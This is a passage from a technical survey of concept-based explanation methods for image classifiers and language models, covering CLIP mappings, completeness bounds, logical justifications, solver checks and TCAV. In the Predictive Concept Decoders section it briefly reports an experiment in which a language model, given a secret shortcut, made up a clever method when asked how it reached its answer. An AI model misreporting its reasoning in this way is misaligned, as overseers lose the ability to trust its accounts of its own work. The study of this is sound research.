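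The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together. Some of the similarity follows from the design, since the false positives are images to which the original probe responds, and annotators may have overlooked a few horses. The accuracy is harder to explain this way, and suggests that much of an ordinary probe's success comes from fields, fences and riders. Performance on the training data did not reveal this, because the ordinary probes separated their 100 training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. A probe could do the same with shuffled labels, since there are far more activations than images.

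The explanation also depends on which labelled images are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet18, which was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One of their methods predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. For an ice hockey arena, the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" helped to explain cornfields only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12.0% of the images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

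Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes recognised their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity under 0.1. Redundant activations allow many directions to predict the same concept, so this doesn't prove that either direction is wrong, but editing the activations along one would change quite different numbers from editing them along the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the classifier was trained on. A mapping onto CLIP needs no labelled collection for each concept, but its weights still come from one set of images, so it is useful to fit it again on another set and compare the explanations.

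The same study found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are meant to explain. It measured this using average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than every concept in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The toilet score may therefore depend on recognising the bathroom more than the reverse.

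Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That rule is too strict, since a classifier can combine several weak cues into a reliable answer. But if a linear model can barely predict a concept from a network's features, that concept is unlikely to be the main reason for a confident label.

### Errors in the concept detector

Comparing concept scores with human labels, as Moayeri and colleagues did on RIVAL10, reveals errors but not where they arose. Scoring the same images with CLIP's own image encoder helps to locate them:

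| CLIP's own scores against human labels | Mapped scores against human labels | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | None visible for this concept |
| Good | Poor | The classifier lacks the concept, or the mapping loses it |
| Poor | Poor | Probably CLIP or the wording of the phrase |
| Poor | Good | CLIP's image encoder, but not its text embedding |

The last row is possible because the mapped scores use CLIP's text encoder but get their image information from the classifier. For example, most networks outperformed CLIP on plain patches of colour.

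Even the top row provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because the labels record what is in the photograph, not what the classifier encodes. A mapping that infers the stripe from the bill can agree with the labels perfectly even if the classifier doesn't encode the stripe. Retained accuracy has a similar limitation. Comparing the mapping's output with the labels can also miss a bias that CLIP shares with the labelled images. If CLIP associates "kitchen" with "woman" and the two often appear together in the images, the agreement will seem to confirm the association. Testing each concept separately within groups of images is more informative than calculating a single average.

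The list of candidate concepts can also bring in outside information. Yamauchi and colleagues tailor the list to each photograph and its predicted class, so nearly every concept on it is likely to sound reasonable. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the mapping worked. A simple control would keep the list but use the activations from another photograph. If the top concepts still seem convincing, their plausibility comes from the list.

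Readers can't be relied on to catch these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers which concepts were present in an image and which of four classes the classifier had predicted. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, but only 56.8% when they had 32. With 8 concepts, their choices led to the right class 64.8% of the time, barely more than the 60.0% achieved by other participants who saw example pictures without any concepts. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds some methods use.

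### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones, and the mapping carries over the gap between them. Least squares with a constant term reproduces the average of its targets, so the average mapped embedding over the training images equals the average CLIP image embedding, which is far from the phrases' embeddings.

To see how the gap distorts an explanation, write an image embedding as the average image m plus a deviation d, and a phrase embedding as the average phrase n plus a deviation e. Their dot product is

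(m + d) · (n + e) = m · n + m · e + d · n + d · e

The term m · n is the same for every pair. The term d · n depends only on the photograph, so it doesn't affect how phrases rank for that photograph. But m · e depends only on the phrase, and it raises the scores of some phrases for every photograph. Only d · e measures whether this photograph fits this phrase better than other photographs do.

Suppose the average photograph scores 0.24 with "feathers" and 0.20 with "red stripe", and a photograph of a woodpecker scores 0.24 and 0.22. "Feathers" has the higher score, but only "red stripe" distinguishes this photograph from the average one.

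Human labels may not reveal this error. AUROC compares the scores of different photographs for one phrase, and m · e is the same for all of them. An explanation ranks different phrases for one photograph, so m · e can change the ranking. A phrase could therefore have an AUROC of 1 and still appear at the top of every explanation. The control is to score each phrase on a large set of unrelated photographs. If a phrase scores as highly on those as on the photograph being explained, it explains nothing about that photograph.

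Canizales and colleagues use mean-centring, which removes m and n and leaves d · e. The result still depends on which images the average includes. Averaging over bird photographs removes "feathers" from most bird explanations, while averaging over all of ImageNet keeps it. Centring also corrects only the position of the two cones, not any difference in their shape.

### Completeness

Even correctly named concepts may leave out most of what determines the output. Completeness is the question of whether the concepts suffice to rebuild it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split a classifier into a part h that produces the activations and a part g that turns them into the output. An encoder E converts the activations into concept scores, and a decoder D converts the scores back into activations. Their framework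 defines three errors, each a root mean square over a set of images:

- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the original activations h(x) and the rebuilt ones D(E(h(x))).
- The fidelity error, FE, is the difference between the output g(h(x)) and the output g(D(E(h(x)))) from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest error that any function of the concept scores can achieve in predicting the output.

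They satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

where L is a limit on how much g can magnify a change in the activations. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the scores and running g is one way of predicting the output from them, so the best way can't be worse. If g is a single linear layer producing one class score, L is the length of that class's weight vector.

The two-channel network, whose weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for "red stripe" and 0.1 and 0.9 for the class, illustrates incompleteness. Suppose one photograph has channel averages of 1 and 1, and another has 1.1 and 0.1. Both score 1.0 for "red stripe", so no function of that score alone can tell them apart, but their class scores are 1.0 and 0.2. If they are the only two photographs, the best prediction of the class score is 0.6 for both, and the completeness error is 0.4.

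Adding an independent concept score reduces the error to zero, even if the concept's name is absurd. Suppose the score for "teapot" is 0.5 times the first average plus 0.2 times the second. The class score can then be recovered exactly, as about 6.15 times "teapot" minus 3.31 times "red stripe". A long enough list of arbitrary phrases can be complete, so completeness can't show that the names are right. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the recovery of outputs and that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

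They tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with five ways of finding concepts without labels and with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. All the bounds held, but they were loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit set by the reconstruction error just before the final layer, and about a tenth of the limit after the last residual stage. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affected the output. Fitting new functions to the concept scores reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the decoders were close to the best the researchers could find.

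The framework also covers how much each concept contributes to the output. If the decoder and the rest of the classifier are both affine, the concepts' contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the output computed from the rebuilt activations, which may still differ from the original classifier's output. For a nonlinear decoder, the upper bound on the error in the contributions was two to three orders of magnitude above the actual error, too loose to be of practical use.

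These tests did not involve CLIP, but they suggest a similar test for the mapping method. Canizales and colleagues learn a second mapping from CLIP's space back to the classifier's. Mapping the classifier's embedding of an image to CLIP's space and back, then running the final layer on the result, measures the fidelity error of the whole space. Rebuilding the embedding from the image's scores for a list of phrases measures the fidelity error of that list. In both cases, the resulting outputs should be compared with the classifier's original outputs, including its mistakes, and not with the correct labels. Moayeri and colleagues obtained 93.8% accuracy from 28 concept scores, which shows that the scores can predict the true class but not that they can reproduce ResNet-50's outputs.

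### Training to predict the model's behaviour

Another reply to the objection is to train the mapping for a different goal. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict a language model's behaviour correctly by answering questions about the model from its activations. They study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear encoder compares the model's activations at each token (a word or part of a word) with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 strongest matches as concepts. The decoder, a copy of the model with a small set of trainable weights added, receives these concepts and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

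Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder on web text. The model reads a passage, the encoder compresses the activations from the last 16 tokens, and the decoder uses the result to predict the next 16. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the model has assumed about a user, such as marital status. They keep only conversations in which the model's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumption, so the labels reflect the model's behaviour. Once it had trained on enough web text, the system matched LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder sees all the activations, on two attributes held out from training, age and gender.

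This addresses part of the objection, because a fluent answer gets no credit if it predicts the wrong behaviour, and every answer passes through a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be to train the concept scores to predict the classifier's own labels, including its mistakes. However, this could cause the scores to carry class information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage in concept bottleneck models.

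But most of the training does not use the model's behaviour. The web-text stage trains the decoder to predict how the passage actually continues. Huang and colleagues trained it to match the model's predictions instead and got similar but slightly worse results. The decoder can also succeed by recovering the model's input text and answering from the decoder's own knowledge. This is the extreme case of the flexible mapping.

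*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on LatentQA's method, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama, a decoder that read the activations averaged 64% correct, the same as an ordinary Llama given only the text. With Ministral, another language model, the decoder averaged 61%, and the text alone gave 68%. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. When the decoder had knowledge that the studied model lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. These experiments did not include Predictive Concept Decoders, whose bottleneck restricts what gets through, but the same input-only baseline is needed there. For images, that means giving the photograph directly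 to CLIP. If the mapped activations yield the same concepts, they may have added nothing about the classifier.

This explanation could account for some of Huang and colleagues' own results. In one test, they asked the model for a prime number that it could not name unaided and included the answer as a secret shortcut. When asked directly, the model usually made up a clever method, whereas the decoder often reported the shortcut. But the shortcut was in the text, so a decoder that recovered the text could report it without detecting that the model had used it. In a better test, they added the direction for a concept, such as oceans, to the activations for the message "Hi." The decoder named the added concept more often than LatentQA or the model itself did, although the text contained no clue to it.

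The concept descriptions are also uncertain. A separate automated system writes them from passages that strongly activate each concept, and one of the concepts that helped identify a user as male was described as the token "Jeff". In another test, the model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing safety, while the decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description includes legal contexts was active in 48 of the 50 cases, but the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active when the model answers a harmless request.

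The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In about 30% of these cases, the decoder's output described the model as considering times and dates, and in over 90%, concepts related to dates were among the most active. An earlier study had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates made the model compare the numbers correctly.

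## Turning concept scores into reasons

A photograph of a Northern Flicker might have high concept scores for "red stripe", "dotted belly" and "branch". A user can't tell from this list alone which concepts were enough for the label, or whether the classifier would have answered differently without them. To turn scores into reasons, researchers have combined the scores with written definitions of the classes, tested which sets of concepts preserve or change the output, and checked rules such as "if the classifier answers 'truck', wheels score higher than ears".

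### Deriving the output from definitions

An ontology is a set of concepts and logical statements, called axioms, about how those concepts relate. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) used one to justify the outputs of three classifiers for computer-drawn trains from the XTRAINS dataset. Each classifier recognised one type of train, A, B or C, with about 99% accuracy. Each learned from the type labels alone, without the ontology's other concepts or its axioms.

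To read a concept from a classifier, the researchers trained a small probe, which they call a mapping network. It has either a single neuron or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. It uses about 10,500 activations from the classifier's last stages to predict whether the concept is present. Each probe needed 800 labelled images for training and 200 more for validation.

The researchers expected the probes to work best for concepts relevant to a classifier's task. They call a concept relevant to a class if some set of facts implies the class only once the concept is added, and the concept doesn't contradict those facts. "Reinforced car" is relevant to type A, for example, because a train with a passenger car is type A if it also has a reinforced car. Of the eleven concepts they tried, the relevant ones usually gave the highest accuracy, and no probe could detect "open-roof car", which is irrelevant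 to all three types. But the type C classifier also encoded "long train" because most type C trains in the data are long, even though the definition of type C doesn't require it.

For one picture that the second classifier had labelled type B, the probes reported a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, then derived the label from four statements:

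- This train is a long train.
- This train is a freight train.
- A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- A train is type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.

A justification J for an output φ is a set of facts and axioms that implies φ, but no longer does if any one of them is removed. One output can have several justifications.

The researchers looked for justifications for 1,000 images per classifier, all showing the type it was trained to recognise:

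| Classifier | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" means only that the probes had read every concept in the proof correctly. The reasoner takes the classifier's output as the statement to prove, and the axioms describe how people define the types. If the classifier had recognised type B by some unrelated pattern in the drawings, the reasoner would have produced the same proof, provided the activations still carried the concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this, describing the justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output and comparing them to the reasons people find for a choice after making it.

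They moved a grey square across 100 images and recorded the outputs of twelve probes. Judging by eye, they could explain 94% of the resulting maps from the concept, so most probes seem to respond to the right part of the train. They also searched for the smallest set of activations each probe needed. Four were enough for "war train" and two for "empty train", both with over 99% accuracy. The classifier is more likely to have computed a concept itself if a probe can detect it from a few activations than if the probe needs thousands.

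A wrong concept reading can have very different effects on the proof. If the probe in the example had missed the freight train, the facts and axioms would have implied that the train is not type B. The reasoner would have found no justification, and the user would have noticed a problem. If the probe for "passenger train" had wrongly reported one, the reasoner would have found a second, shorter proof that was logically valid but had a false premise. The researchers suggest, but did not test, repairing contradictions by adding or removing as few facts as possible. Such a repair could hide a classifier error, because the same contradiction arises when the probes are right and the classifier is wrong.

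### Learning the rules from examples

Many tasks have no ontology, so Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues learned the rules as well in *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (2022). *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a set of slides by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues on this research, describes how a program induces rules that predict the classifier's output from the concepts the probes detect.

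When the concepts described whole trains, the program recovered the ontology's definitions, such as "type A means a war train or an empty train". These rules agreed with the three classifiers on 98.8% to 99.8% of images. When the concepts described single wagons, agreement was 94.6% to 98.2%. The rule for type A then required either a passenger car or no freight wagon, and either a reinforced car or no passenger car. This is equivalent to the original definition because it accepts trains that have both a passenger car and a reinforced car, and trains that carry neither passengers nor freight.

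Low agreement with the classifier can also reveal an inadequate list of concepts. With one list of five concepts, the program could find no better rule for type A than that every train belongs to it, which agreed with the classifier half the time. Twenty random lists of five concepts averaged 72.6% agreement.

Another experiment tested whether the rules depend on the classifier or only on the data. The researchers modified the dataset so that two different rules fitted its labels, one using a pair of features at the top of the image and the other a pair at the bottom. Rules induced from the dataset's labels were always the same. The researchers then trained 50 classifiers and induced rules from the concepts that the probes read from each. Of the resulting rules, 22% used the top pair, 42% the bottom pair and 36% other combinations. The classifiers had apparently learned different solutions,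 and the mapped concepts reflected them. This is much better evidence about the classifiers than the proofs from a fixed ontology, though the rules still show only associations.

Related research applies induction to single neurons. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a form of concept induction in which images that strongly activate a neuron serve as positive examples and images that weakly activate it serve as negative ones. Researchers then check the induced concept on newly retrieved images. This method identifies the objects a neuron responds to, but not which of their visual properties matter.

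### Sets of concepts that preserve or change the output

Changing one concept at a time can miss a reason for a classifier's output. Suppose the classifier outputs "Northern Flicker" whenever its embedding contains either "red stripe" or both "dotted belly" and "long bill". If all three are present, removing any one leaves the output unchanged, so each appears to contribute nothing.

Canizales and colleagues look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the label, whichever of the other concepts one erases. In the example there are two, {red stripe} and {dotted belly, long bill}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label while all other concepts stay. Here these are {red stripe, dotted belly} and {red stripe, long bill}. Write g for the classifier's final layer, e(S) for the embedding after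 erasing the set of concepts S, k for the original label and V for the full list of concepts. A set X is then

- sufficient if g(e(S)) = k for every S contained in V without X;
- contrastive if g(e(S)) ≠ k for some S contained in X.

An explanation is a set that meets one of these conditions and has no smaller subset that also does.

With 300 concepts on the list, testing whether two of them suffice would require 2²⁹⁸ erasures. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the final layer is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. Each test then takes only one run. Erasing everything outside X shows whether X suffices, and erasing only X shows whether the label changes. They report empirical support for the assumption, but a concept that favours another class could violate it. A set that passes the single-run test might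 then fail when some of the other concepts are present.

Erasure takes place in CLIP's space, and the researchers then map the result back for the final layer. If m is the mapped embedding, C a table with one concept vector per column, and s the list of desired scores, their own erasure method computes

r = m − C G⁺(Cᵀm − s), where G = CᵀC

Each entry in s is 0 for an erased concept and the original dot product for a retained one. The generalised inverse G⁺ corrects for overlap between the concept vectors. For a single vector c of length 1, the formula reduces to r = m − (c · m)c, which removes the part of m that points along c. The researchers also tried two existing erasure methods, LEACE and SPLiCE.

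The simplest of their three algorithms tests each concept alone and then every pair, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found. The second uses the fact that every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one, as in the woodpecker example. It picks a set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation found so far and erases all other concepts. If the label stays the same, the algorithm removes superfluous concepts from the set until it is minimal. If the label changes, the erased concepts contain a contrastive explanation, and the algorithm reduces them to a minimal set in the same way. The third algorithm tests explanations found for one image on other images with the same label or the same error.

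Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs from RIVAL10 and satellite images from EuroSAT. A single image often had a great many explanations. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 had labelled pasture, the third algorithm found more than 10,000 minimal sufficient sets per image on average. Choosing any one of these sets is rather arbitrary, because the concept list contains many near-synonyms and related terms. In most groups of images, however, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, meaning that at least one applied to each. Sets of one or two concepts typically covered more images than larger sets.

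The groups contained only images that kept their label when the researchers applied the procedure without erasing any concept. This precaution is sensible because mapping an embedding to CLIP's space and back can change the label by itself, but it means the coverage figures omit images for which the method fails before any concept is erased. SPLiCE often left no usable VGG19 images.

These explanations depend on the classifier's computation in a way that the train proofs don't, because the final layer has to produce each answer. But a "sufficient" set of concepts is sufficient only when combined with whatever the concept list doesn't cover. In a 512-dimensional space, erasing all 300 concepts with the formula above leaves at least 212 independent directions untouched.

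The tests also can't show that a direction's name accurately describes what it represents. For pictures of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations included {fairy} and {coal}, and for ships they included {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. CLIP itself was the classifier in these cases, so a mapping between models can't have caused the odd names. Erasing the directions did affect the output, but "sausage" is evidently a poor description of what its direction represents. Canizales and colleagues found the least plausible explanations for VGG19 and suspect its mapping is the cause, so a poor mapping may add errors of this kind.

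### Checking a rule with a solver

A user may already have a rule in mind that a good classifier should satisfy. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write such rules in a small logical language. Its basic statement compares two concept scores, as in wheels > ears, and a typical rule is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

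The experiment used a ResNet18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10's ten classes and an affine mapping to CLIP with an R² of 0.786. Each of the 18 annotated attributes counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing the six attributes relevant to trucks with the twelve that were not gave 72 comparisons for trucks, and there were 522 over all classes. On test photographs of trucks, most of these comparisons held with high probability. Comparisons involving "text" were less likely to hold, even with CLIP's own embeddings, so the weakness isn't specific to the classifier.

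A test on photographs can't rule out violations, so Mangal and colleagues used a solver to search a whole region of the embedding space for a point that the classifier labels "truck" even though "ears" scores higher than "wheels". If the solver finds no such point, the rule holds throughout the region.

The search is easy because every condition is linear. The final layer of this ResNet18 is linear, so each condition for the label "truck" is a weighted sum of activations. The comparison of scores looks harder, because a cosine contains the length of the mapped embedding m. But both sides divide by the same length, which cancels out. If q₁ and q₂ are the vectors for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, the rule requires

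(q₁ − q₂) · m > 0, with m = Wᵀz + b

This is a linear condition on the classifier's embedding z. The solver needed at most a few seconds per rule.

The region is hard to choose. Mangal and colleagues took the smallest and largest value of each activation over the images labelled "truck" and searched the resulting box. This box contains combinations of values that no photograph produces. For example, suppose there are only two activations, which equal the scores for "wheels" and "ears", and two truck images have the values (2, 1) and (5, 4). "Wheels" is higher in both, but their box also contains (2, 4), where "ears" is higher.

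Violations became smaller when the researchers used only correctly classified images, and smaller still when they grouped these images by similar patterns of active neurons. Two of the eleven truck boxes and one of the ten car boxes satisfied every rule, but each of these three contained only one point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and that violations are often due to noise in how the regions are defined.

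A successful proof would show that whenever the classifier labels an input in the region "truck", the scores are in the expected order. The proof uses the classifier's actual final layer, but it doesn't show that this layer relies on wheels, since a correlated feature could guarantee the same order. The meaning of the scores is also an assumption. In one counterexample, ResNet18 labelled a plane "ship", while CLIP correctly labelled it "plane". Mapping ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and comparing it with CLIP's class phrases also gave "ship".

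### Locating faults

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use disagreements of this kind to find where an error arose. They divide the same ResNet18 into an encoder, which produces the embedding, and a head, which is the final layer. For each misclassified image that CLIP labels correctly, they classify the mapped embedding with CLIP's class phrases. If this classification is also wrong, they attribute the error to the encoder. If it is right, they attribute the error to the head, reasoning that the embedding contained enough information for a correct answer.

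ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of these errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the procedure, they damaged parts of the network by randomising some of its weights:

| Damaged part | Attributed to encoder | Attributed to head |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| Final layer | 101 | 4,571 |
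| One block of layers inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two results are convincing. In the third, the fault was in the encoder, but the procedure attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Damage to the encoder can evidently disrupt the final layer while leaving the mapped embedding good enough to classify with CLIP's phrases. The mapping and the phrases together amount to another linear classifier on the same activations, so a "head error" means only that this second classifier gets the image right. Some of the 84 errors may therefore have started in the encoder.

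To explain errors in terms of concepts, Hu and colleagues measure how often each of 324 score comparisons holds for correctly and incorrectly classified images. For trucks, the average difference between the two was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They take this as support for the attribution, because a faulty encoder should disturb more concepts. But the error groups contained only 8 and 14 images, so a single image changes a proportion by 0.125 in the first and 0.071 in the second, and these group sizes could explain the contrast. For encoder errors, the largest differences mostly involved "wheels" and "text". This is a reasonable guide for collecting more training images, but it hardly establishes why the encoder failed.

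### Flagging errors at run time

The same comparisons can help detect wrong labels. For a new image labelled "truck", Hu and colleagues record which of the 324 comparisons hold. They then measure how much these overlap with two stored patterns, one from images correctly labelled "truck" and one from images wrongly given that label. If the overlap is larger with the pattern from wrongly labelled images, they flag the new image. Besides the classifier, this check needs only the mapping and the stored patterns, so CLIP's image encoder doesn't have to run.

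They tested the system on ordinary errors and on adversarial images, which contain small disturbances computed to mislead the classifier. Three of the attacks limited the change to each pixel:

| Kind of image | Problem images flagged | Normal images not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
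| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

Hu and colleagues report detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary errors. This is roughly the average of the two columns for the attacks, but the overall figures for ordinary errors don't support it. Hu and colleagues point to much better results for individual classes, such as 80% of errors flagged for trucks, but the held-back quarter of the test set contained only about 41 errors, or four per class. Every class has a detection rate of at least 50%, which is incompatible with the overall rate of 16.3% if both describe the same test, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The system also flagged 92% of the correct classifications for horses.

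If the overall figures are accurate, the system would flag about 7 of the 41 errors and 59 of the roughly 1,209 correct answers. Only about one flag in nine would mark a real error, which is still better than the one in thirty expected from flagging images at random. The system would miss the other 34 errors.

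## TCAV and network dissection

When Hu and colleagues compare "wheels" with "ears", they rely on CLIP for the meaning of both words. Two older methods, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and network dissection, define concepts with images instead and look for them directly in the classifier's activations. TCAV uses example images that a user collects, while network dissection uses images in which annotators have outlined the concepts. Neither method changes the classifier or needs a second network or a mapping.

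### From example images to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer questions such as how much stripes matter when a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things, perhaps from an image search engine, and a second set of random pictures, then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

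The next step measures how the class score responds when the activations move along v. Write f(x) for the activations of image x and h for the rest of the classifier, from that layer to the class score before it becomes a probability. The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the class score, so S(x) is positive if a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of positive derivatives among the images of the class:

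TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. Striped images average (5, 4) and random images average (1, 1), with the same even spread around each average. The best boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the averages, so v points along (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. If the zebra score is 3a₁ − a₂², its gradient is (3, −2a₂), and four photographs of zebras might give these results:

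| Activations | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | (3, −1) | 1.8 |
| (3, 1) | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| (5, 1.5) | (3, −3) | 0.6 |
| (4, 3) | (3, −6) | −1.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would be the same if those three were each 0.001, because it depends only on the derivatives' signs.

A derivative also describes only the effect of a small step. In the last photograph, slightly more of the concept would lower the zebra score. But the photograph's activations lie five units along v from (0, 0), and its score is 3, compared with 0 at (0, 0). Removing the concept entirely would therefore lower the score from 3 to 0, even though the derivative for stripes is negative.

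The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. At ResNet-50's embedding, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear only at earlier layers.

### The significance test and the zebra

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. If it does not, they discard the concept.

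The test removes unstable vectors, but a concept can pass it without being important. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily. Every run also uses the same concept images, so if all the striped pictures happen to be close-ups, the vector may consistently represent close-ups.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used convolutional classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For the class "zebra", they compared the concepts "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged". At one middle layer "dotted" scored high, but the significance test rejected the vectors from that layer. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always scored highest. In many of these experiments, including the one on zebras, they trained each texture's vector against the other textures rather than random pictures, so the result shows that stripes matter more than dots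 but not that they matter more than the mane or the grass.

Other results were less obvious. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. The dumbbell result required only 30 pictures per concept.

A better, though small, test of TCAV compared its scores with the networks' behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see how far accuracy fell. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture whatever the share of wrong captions, and the picture concept got a higher TCAV score than the caption concept. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the share of wrong captions rose, and the picture's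 TCAV score rose too. When 50 crowd workers judged two of the networks from saliency maps, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time.

TCAV is also useful for concepts too specialised for everyday words. One network that Kim and colleagues studied grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm scored fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

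### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

A linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training a classifier does not require its activations to be arranged that way. In their example, a classifier distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear final layer can separate the classes, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the other two.

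Their remedy is to measure how close an image's activations h lie to the examples:

ρ(h) = average κ(h, images with the concept) − average κ(h, images without it)

The kernel κ is a function, such as exp(−distance²), that is large when two sets of activations are close together. With one example at each corner of the square, the density ρ is about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at the tigers and zebras, and −0.48 at the lions and cows. For larger sets of examples, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with such a kernel. Its curved boundary encloses the concept activation region, which may consist of several separate clusters.

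"Concept Activation Regions" tests curved regions on handwritten digits, heartbeats and CUB's bird photographs, and reports that they describe where concepts lie much more accurately than flat boundaries do. The comparison has to use new examples, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training examples.

A curved boundary has no single direction, so TCAV's derivative can't be taken. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace it with the TCAR score, the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so if every zebra photograph falls inside the region for "stripes", TCAR is 1 even for a classifier that recognises zebras by their manes. TCAR is therefore weaker evidence than TCAV that the output depends on the concept. TCAR scores agreed better with human concept annotations than TCAV scores did, as one would expect of a measure of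 how often the concept occurs.

An affine mapping onto CLIP has the same weakness as the linear probe, because it scores every phrase with a weighted sum. In the square, no phrase could pick out the striped animals. A nonlinear translator such as CE-FAM's could, but it could also more easily infer concepts that the classifier doesn't encode.

### Heatmaps and contributions for single images

TCAV measures a concept's influence across a whole class and doesn't show where in an image the concept lies. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a heatmap locating the concept in each image and an estimate of how much the concept contributes to the classifier's output for that image.

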